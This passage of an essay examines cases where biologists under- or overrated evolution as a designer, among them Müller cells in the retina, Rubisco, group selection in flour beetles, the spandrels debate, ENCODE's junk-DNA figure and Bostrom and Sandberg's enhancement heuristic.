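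*Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina* (Franze, Grosche and colleagues, 2007) found that the layers in front of the light-sensing cells blur the image much less than one might expect. Müller cells are long supporting cells that run through the whole thickness of the retina, about 150 micrometers. They bend light more strongly than the nerve cells around them (their refractive index is about 1.38, against 1.36), so they keep light inside, as the glass core of an optical fiber does.

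The researchers shone light through guinea pig retinas and saw a regular pattern of bright spots at the positions of the Müller cells. They then used lasers to hold single living Müller cells between two optical fibers, and measured how much light got from one fiber to the other. When they deliberately misaligned the fibers, up to nine times as much light got across with a cell in place as without one. In mammals, each Müller cell typically leads to one cone, a light-sensitive cell used for sharp daytime vision, and to several rods, which are more sensitive and used at night.

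Later work suggests that Müller cells also sort colors. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes a three-dimensional computer model of the human retina, with cells that have slight wiggles and irregularities like real ones. Technion's *Color sorting in the retina by natural optical fibers* reports that the cells guide green and red light to the cones and let blue and violet light spill over to the rods, which improves daytime peripheral vision up to tenfold. These effects are harder to study in living people, and *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina* notes that observations of Müller cells in living eyes are still limited.

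These findings refute the idea that the layers in front must ruin the image, but they don't show that the backward arrangement is better. A retina that faced the light would not need guides to carry light past the nerves. The layers are also absent from the fovea, the small area that we use for sharp vision, which suggests that they do some harm. And the Müller cells don't remove the blind spot.

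Baden and Nilsson defend the backward-facing retina of vertebrates by arguing that it offers benefits evolution might never have exploited if they had started with a forward-facing one. This could be true even if an engineer who was free to choose would have started with a forward-facing retina.

Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, thinks that many of the refinements only compensate for a poor original layout. His main example is the tapetum, the mirror behind the retina that makes a cat's eyes shine at night. It gives the receptors a second chance to catch light they missed. Vertebrates have evolved a tapetum dozens of times. Octopuses and squids, whose receptors face the light, never have, although many live in the same dark water as fish that have one. Jumping spiders have some eyes with each kind of retina, and only the eyes with backward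 retinas have mirrors.

The spiders are good evidence because both kinds of eye belong to the same animal, though the eyes may differ in other ways that affect whether a mirror is useful. To test the idea directly, Lents proposes measuring how well isolated retinas of both types detect light, then grafting a mirror onto an octopus retina. If octopus receptors already catch nearly all the light, the mirror should hardly help.

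Anyone who expected the layers to blur the image badly was wrong, but not necessarily because they had a low opinion of evolution. Dawkins didn't think that a mindless process must make poor products. In *Good Design*, a chapter about how bats navigate by sound, he calls selection blind and then says that Paley "hardly even began to state the case" for the beauty of living designs. With the retina, he and Williams started from an apparent flaw and concluded that there was no intelligent designer. Their mistake, if they made one, was to judge the layout from a wiring diagram before anyone had measured what the Müller cells do with light.

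### Rubisco

Plants use the enzyme Rubisco to take carbon dioxide from the air and build it into sugar. Biochemists have often treated it as badly designed. A typical plant Rubisco processes only a few molecules of carbon dioxide per second, and it sometimes picks up oxygen instead, which the plant must use energy to undo. Cummins, Kannappan and Gready (2018), in *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation*, call these features a long-standing enigma, since one would expect strong selection for a better enzyme.

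In 2006, Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that Rubisco may be close to the best that chemistry allows. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are hard for an enzyme to tell apart because both are small, simple molecules with little to hold. Rubisco first changes a sugar into a reactive form, which then combines with one gas or the other. To favor carbon dioxide, the enzyme has to stabilize the sugar as the gas is joining it. The more this half-finished molecule resembles the finished combination, the better the enzyme can tell the gases apart. But the enzyme then also holds the finished combination more tightly, and takes longer to split it and start again. On this account, making Rubisco more accurate also makes it slower.

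Some natural variation fits a trade-off between speed and selectivity. *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective* notes that corn and similar plants generally have faster but less selective Rubiscos than plants such as wheat. Corn concentrates carbon dioxide around the enzyme, so selectivity matters less. The paper adds that the overall relationship is more complex than a simple trade-off.

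The main challenge to the 2006 account is statistical. Closely related plants have similar Rubiscos because they inherited them from the same ancestor. If a hundred related species all have a slow, accurate enzyme, they may reflect one evolutionary event, but a simple correlation counts them as a hundred pieces of evidence. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* corrects for this and finds that shared ancestry limited the enzyme more than the trade-offs did. The strongest remaining trade-off is between the enzyme's speed and how readily it binds carbon dioxide, and variation in one explains only about 21 to 37 percent of the variation in the other.

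*Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* reports that Rubisco is still improving, although the gene for its main part has changed more slowly than over 98 percent of other genes. This suggests that the enzyme probably had not reached its limit long ago, but the best compromise may also have shifted as the atmosphere changed.

The trade-off still has defenders. In a commentary on Cummins and colleagues' paper, Tcherkez, Bathellier and colleagues (2018) disputed the claim that Rubisco is less constrained than it seemed, though they admitted that understanding of its chemical mechanism is limited. The *Response* to them draws on about 150 Rubiscos and points out that, as data accumulate, the enzymes are proving far more varied than researchers expected.

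In 2025, chemists at MIT tried to improve a Rubisco through directed evolution, which means repeatedly mutating a gene and keeping the versions that work best. They started with an unusually fast Rubisco from bacteria that live where oxygen is scarce, and made it up to 25 percent more efficient when oxygen was present. This shows that not every natural Rubisco works as well as it could in ordinary air. It is weaker evidence about plant Rubiscos, because the bacteria had never needed an enzyme that copes with much oxygen.

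Biochemists were surprised by Rubisco because they expected selection to have produced something better, so it would be unfair to blame their original complaint on a belief that evolution is stupid. They compared Rubisco with faster enzymes that don't have to tell two such similar gases apart, when they needed to compare it with other enzymes that could do the same job. They couldn't make that comparison without knowing which combinations of speed and accuracy are chemically possible, and researchers still don't fully know. The trade-off between speed and accuracy made Rubisco seem less badly designed, but it didn't prove that evolution had found the best compromise.

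## When has overrating evolution led to wrong predictions?

The biochemists puzzled by Rubisco had expected natural selection to build a better enzyme, so if anything they overrated it. Other people have expected evolution to act like a wise planner who looks after a whole species or gives every part of an organism a job. *An Alien God* quotes George Williams's complaint that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for people's benefit. A gene for rattles can spread only if the snakes that carry it leave more young. Yudkowsky also mentions old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A kind planner would let them die painlessly. A gene for painless death would do no harm, but it would have no advantage either, because elephants that old no longer reproduce.

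### Do animals limit their breeding for the good of the group?

Most animals could breed until they had eaten all their food, but most populations don't. In 1962 the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding before food runs out. According to Dimond's dissertation on the history of the dispute, he thought that animals gather in displays that show them how numerous they are, and that territories and dominance keep some of them from mating. Groups without such habits would exhaust their food and die out. Similar ideas spread to anthropology. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, recalls that Marvin Harris once explained warfare and male supremacy as population control that helped the group.

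Within a group, animals that limit their breeding tend to lose out to those that don't. Suppose most foxes in a valley raise two cubs a year, which spares the rabbits, and one fox raises four. Her cubs eat the rabbits that the others left, and after enough generations nearly every fox in the valley is her descendant. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, adds that groups die out much more slowly than individuals reproduce, so the faster-breeding foxes usually take over before their group dies out.

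In 1964, John Maynard Smith made this argument with a model in which mice start colonies in separate haystacks. Some of the mice carry a gene that makes them keep breeding when food is short. If one of them enters a haystack, its descendants take over before the mice leave and mix again. Mice without the gene, which breed less when food is short, therefore last only in haystacks that no carrier has reached. Wynne-Edwards objected that real groups don't behave like this, and Maynard Smith later admitted that he should have stressed the extinction of groups.

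The general condition for restraint to spread is

cost / benefit < r,

where the cost is the offspring that a restrained animal gives up, the benefit is the extra offspring its neighbors have as a result, and r is its average relatedness to those neighbors. If restraint costs a fox one cub and gives her neighbors two more between them, r has to be above 0.5, which is the relatedness of full siblings. Foxes in a valley are seldom that closely related.

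Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) describes a simulation that was more favorable to restraint. Altruism cost 3 percent of fitness, groups made up only of altruists were twice as fit as wholly selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20 percent of the animals that died. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexisted. The altruists disappeared when the groups had 50 members or the cost rose to 6 percent.

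Having few young can be the best way to have many descendants. A bird that lays four large eggs and raises three chicks does better than one that lays eight small eggs and raises two. Williams showed that this explanation closely fits known cases of apparent restraint. It can also explain why elephants and lions have few young, which some of Yudkowsky's readers had cited when they objected that something must be restraining these animals.

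Yudkowsky writes that observation settled the dispute by showing that predators did not restrain their breeding. He admits he has forgotten which species it was about, so this is weak evidence. Experiments on flour beetles are better evidence, but they don't fully support either side.

### Wade's flour beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tested selection among groups directly, using red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) kept in small containers of flour. Each treatment had 48 populations, each founded by 16 adults. After 37 days he counted the adults and started a new round. In one treatment he founded the new populations from the largest old ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment every population founded its own successor, so selection acted only among the beetles within each population.

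Selection among individuals shrank the control populations from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution plans for the good of the group. Selection among groups also worked, and the selected populations diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200 percent.

Wynne-Edwards had imagined that selection for small populations would produce restrained parents. Yudkowsky reports that Wade's adult beetles ate eggs and larvae instead. He concludes that people who expected restraint had picked the outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason it would happen. This criticism is fair, but his account leaves out that Wade also selected for large populations and got them. The beetles changed in fertility, speed of development and body weight as well as in cannibalism.

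*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists 12 laboratory studies of selection among groups. All found a significant response, usually far larger than the older models suggested. Goodnight gives two main reasons why the models were too low. Many assumed that the members of successful groups mix before forming new ones, whereas Wade kept them together in his experiments, so differences between groups could build up. The models also assumed that each gene has a separate effect, but an animal's success often depends on its companions' genes.

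Goodnight selected whole communities of two beetle species for the size of one species' population or for how many beetles emigrated. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines vanished. When he paired a selected species with an unselected strain of the other species, the differences in emigration returned, but the differences in population size did not. Selection for population size had acted on how those two particular strains interacted.

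Selection among individuals can even backfire. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that breeding from the plants with the largest leaves produced plants with smaller leaves. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to raise egg production in caged hens. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers often bullied their neighbors and kept them from laying. Breeding from all the hens in the best cages instead raised production 160 percent in six generations. The essay was written by an advocate of group selection, but the comparison is a good one because the hens in each cage were sisters under both methods.

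In these experiments a person decided which groups would reproduce, and nature may rarely select among groups so strongly, though it sometimes does. Some house mice carry a gene variant called *t*. A male with one copy passes it on in 85 to 95 percent of his sperm instead of half, but a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that *t* should make up about 70 percent of the copies of this gene, but the observed figure was 36 percent. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and if both are sterile the group dies out along with its copies of *t*.

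Wynne-Edwards was wrong to expect restraint as a rule, but biologists who later dismissed group selection altogether also went too far. In 1983, the biologist David Sloan Wilson described group selection as one of the most thoroughly rejected ideas in the field.

### Does every trait have a purpose?

Tooby writes that logic, mathematical models and empirical tests eliminated ideas like Wynne-Edwards's. Biologists then rebuilt their field by focusing on genes instead of groups and explaining traits by what selection favored them for, an approach called adaptationism. Lewontin thought that adaptationists overrated evolution in their own way. He and the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked them in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The title refers to Dr. Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

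Gould and Lewontin's main example was St. Mark's Basilica in Venice. Its central dome rests on four round arches, which leaves a tapering triangle at each corner. The triangles are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed them for that purpose. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits and assume that selection shaped each one for some job. If one explanation fails, biologists propose another, and if a trait works badly, they call it the best available compromise. They never have to consider that the trait may be a by-product, or that it spread by chance.

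One of Gould and Lewontin's cases was a prediction that failed. David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterward. The returning males at first attacked both the model and their own mates, but they attacked the model less each time and almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash argued that a male should guard against rivals before the eggs are laid, when he could still end up raising another male's young. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the model was harmless. The obvious test was to show it to a male for the first time after his mate had laid. When other researchers repeated Barash's experiment, with some changes, in the closely related eastern bluebird, the males never attacked their mates.

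Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that builders have several ways to fill the corners under a dome. The builders in Venice may well have chosen smooth triangles because they suit mosaics, so the triangles are not a clear case of a by-product. He also argued that biologists have to ask what a trait is for, and that Gould and Lewontin had shown only that some people do this carelessly. He is right on both counts, although Gould and Lewontin never denied that selection builds eyes and objected to assuming that it builds every trait.

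Maynard Smith had offered a better defense a year before their paper. When a biologist calculates the best possible behavior and compares it with what animals do, he is testing whether he has correctly identified what selection favors and what limits it, not whether evolution is perfect. Geoffrey Parker, for example, studied how long male dung flies mate. A longer mating fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less, and the male could spend that time looking for another female. Parker measured both effects and calculated that the best duration was about 41 minutes. The flies took about 36. Unlike Barash's explanation, this calculation would have failed if the flies had mated for ten minutes or two hours.

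Goodnight notes that adaptationist reasoning has had "stunning successes", such as explaining unusual sex ratios, and "dismal failures", such as Wynne-Edwards's theory. In his view, its weakness is that biologists can usually think of several plausible histories for a trait, and the most plausible one may not be what happened.

### Is 80 percent of the human genome functional?

In September 2012, ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a collaboration of more than 400 scientists, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of the human genome. News reports announced the end of "junk DNA", the large part of the genome that most biologists had thought useless. Some people had expected this, including Dembski, who wrote in 1998 that if organisms are designed, we should expect as much of their DNA as possible to have a function.

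The figure depended on how ENCODE defined function. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if cells copied it into RNA, certain proteins attached to it, or it was packaged in a characteristic way, as long as the result was repeatable in at least one type of cell. The RNA criterion alone covered about 62 percent of the genome. By this definition, a stretch can be functional even if deleting it would have no effect on a person.

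Comparisons between species give a much lower figure. Selection removes many of the mutations that damage useful DNA, so useful DNA changes more slowly than useless DNA. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands et al., 2014) estimates that selection currently protects 8.2 percent of the genome, and a 2023 comparison of 240 mammals put the share at 10.7 percent or more. This method can miss DNA that became useful recently, or that matters only as a spacer between other parts. But for the earlier, higher figure to be right as well, the method would have to miss about seven eighths of the functional DNA. Onions are another difficulty for the higher figure, because their genome is about five times as large as ours and an onion seems unlikely to need that much more information.

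Researchers can test whether the biochemical activity is a sign of function by giving cells DNA that never evolved to do anything in them. Luthra and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Activity Is the Default DNA State in Eukaryotes*, found that yeast copied more than 99 percent of such DNA into RNA. For human cells, they used a computer model, which predicted that scrambled DNA would often carry the same chemical signs of activity as real DNA. Very high activity may be a better sign of function, because it was rare in DNA without an evolutionary history.

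In *Synthetic Reversed Sequences Reveal Default Genomic States*, Camellato and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of 101,000 letters of human DNA around one gene, which destroys the gene's instructions but keeps the general composition. The reversed DNA was active throughout in yeast cells, but mouse stem cells shut it down and made no RNA from it. This suggests that mammalian cells don't automatically make RNA from every piece of DNA, and that some of the activity ENCODE measured may need an explanation other than noise. But the experiment tested only one stretch of DNA in one type of mouse cell, and RNA can also come from useless DNA that happens to lie near a working gene or an old virus.

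The ENCODE researchers got the 80 percent figure by using a broad definition of function, and they featured it prominently in their summary. They didn't reason that evolution is wise and must therefore have cleaned up the genome. Readers who took 80 percent as the share of the genome that people need came closer to treating evolution as a planner, since they assumed that a cell wouldn't do so much chemistry for nothing. But it might, because selection can hardly remove a short stretch of useless DNA from a small population. A thousand useless letters lengthen the human genome by one part in 3 million, and in a population of 10,000, chance outweighs any disadvantage much smaller than one in 10,000.

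### Why haven't we already evolved to be that way?

People also rely on evolution's wisdom when they decide whether to change the human body. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, tried to work out when this is sensible. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford University, suggest asking of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They pretend that evolution is a superb engineer, then look for reasons why a worse engineer could still improve on its work. They find three:

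1. Changed trade-offs. The human body suits the life of hunter-gatherers, and conditions have changed. The brain is 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a serious cost when food was scarce.
2. Differing values. Selection favors whatever leads to more descendants, and people want other things too. This is why nobody has evolved a contraceptive switch.
3. Evolutionary restrictions. Some changes are beyond evolution's reach, such as teeth coated in diamond, or would need several mutations at once. Others haven't had time to spread.

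The sickle-cell gene illustrates a restriction on evolution. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause a dangerous anemia. Everyone in a malarial region would ideally have exactly one copy, but a child of two such people has a 25 percent chance of inheriting two. Selection cannot prevent this, though doctors could in principle do so by screening embryos.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) also discusses a pill that improves long-term memory, which a company wants to sell to healthy adults. If the pill works by making the brain burn more sugar, changed trade-offs are a good explanation for why we didn't evolve better memory, because the buyers have plenty to eat. If it uses no more energy, evolutionary restrictions seem a poor explanation, since the body could probably make a substance with the same effect. The remaining explanation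 is differing values. Better memory may have reduced our ancestors' fitness in some way, and the buyers need to know how. If the effect was one they wouldn't mind, they can go ahead. If nobody has any idea what it was, Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a warning that the pill may have a hidden side effect. Researchers have engineered mice with better memories, and the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

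The method gave more reason for optimism about controlling appetite. People evolved to crave calories because food was often scarce, and Yudkowsky notes that an engineer would have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone who was overweight. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that obesity might be solvable with technology not much more advanced than what existed, although attempts so far had had limited success. In a large trial published the same year, people who took the appetite-reducing drug semaglutide lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent on a placebo. This fits their conclusion, but they had only expressed a hope, without giving a date or a probability.

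Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the method assumes evolution has made nearly everything optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the method is meant to find the places where evolution falls short. They argue that overrating evolution would only produce too many warnings, so if a change still passes, that should increase confidence in it.

This answers only part of the objection, because too many warnings can also do harm if they keep people from a useful treatment. Approval also depends on an evolutionary explanation that may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people still have an appendix because a smaller one is more easily infected, so selection cannot shrink it away gradually. If so, removing it might be an improvement. But the appendix also has some role in immunity, and selection may have kept it for that. As Gould and Lewontin complained, a plausible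 history is easy to think of and hard to check. Bostrom and colleagues offer their question only as a sometimes useful addition to clinical trials and detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

### Three ways of predicting

To predict what evolution will do, a person can assume that it is stupid, assume that it is clever, or work from population size, mutation and selection. Here is roughly what each method would have predicted in seven cases.

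| Case | Assume stupid | Assume clever | Model the population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds sprayed with glyphosate | No resistance | Resistance | Resistance, if one seed in a billion has it | Resistance |
| Thymus in newborn mice | Useless | Useful | No prediction | Essential |
| Speed of Rubisco | Slow | Fast | Depends on the chemistry | Slow |
| Breeding when food is short | No restraint | Restraint | Restraint only in special conditions | Little sign of restraint |
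| Share of males in most animals | No prediction | Few males | About half | About half |
| The *t* variant in mice | Very common | Absent | 70 percent, or less with small groups | 36 percent |
| Human genome | Mostly useless | Mostly useful | Much useless DNA | About a tenth protected by selection |

The sex ratio shows most clearly what a model adds. One male elephant seal can father dozens of pups a year, and most males never mate, so a planner who wanted a large population would make few males. But every pup has one father and one mother, so when males are rare, the average male has more young than the average female, and parents who produce sons get more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until males and females are about equally common.

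The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1967 what happens when the young of n mothers mate only with one another, as in some tiny wasps. The best share of sons is then

(n − 1) / 2n,

which is 25 percent for two mothers and 45 percent for ten. With a single mother the formula gives zero, meaning just enough sons to fertilize their sisters. The same reasoning predicts few males in one situation and half in another, and wasps do produce more sons when more mothers share a site. Neither "evolution is stupid" nor "evolution is clever" could have predicted that.

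The model of selection does best in the table, but that is easier when the outcomes are already known. Lewontin's first calculation was off by a factor of two before he accounted for the mice's small groups. In 1997, Bradshaw and colleagues couldn't have known the rate of resistance mutations. Surgeons also couldn't have learned what the thymus does from a model of selection, because that took an experiment. The model's main advantage over "evolution is clever" is that when it fails, someone can find out which number or assumption was wrong, instead of only revising their opinion of evolution.

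### How often are people wrong about evolution?

The table can't show whether overrating evolution is safer than underrating it. Several of the cases are included because somebody made a famous mistake by doing one or the other, so the failures of each assumption partly reflect how the cases were chosen.

Remembered stories have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose biologists have called 1,000 traits useless and were wrong about 20 of them. If people remember all 20 mistakes but only 1 percent of the 980 correct judgments, about two thirds of the roughly 30 cases they remember are mistakes. If the biologists had been wrong about 500 traits, 99 percent of the remembered cases would be mistakes. Orgel's rule looks good in both cases, although in the first it would be wrong about 98 percent of the traits.

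*The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (Hillenmeyer et al., 2008) describes growth tests on collections of yeast strains, each with a different gene deleted, that together covered nearly the whole genome. About 80 percent of the genes seemed unnecessary when the yeast grew in a rich broth. But across 1,144 conditions, with various chemicals and kinds of stress, 97 percent of the deletions affected growth in at least one. With so many tests, some of these effects may be flukes. Still, someone who called a yeast gene useless after testing it only in broth would usually have been wrong. The human genome suggests that someone who called DNA outside genes useless would usually be right, so the error rate depends heavily on what is being predicted.

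To check experts' predictions, researchers could collect every paper from a few journals over a fixed period that called a trait useless, called it an adaptation, or said what a population would evolve. People who didn't know the outcomes would record each prediction and its stated reasons, and others would later judge whether it came true. They would count untested predictions as unresolved. If 20 of 100 resolved predictions were wrong, the error rate would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent. To compare the three methods fairly, forecasters would have to apply each one to the same new cases and write down probabilities in advance, such as the probability that weeds will evolve resistance to a particular herbicide within ten years.
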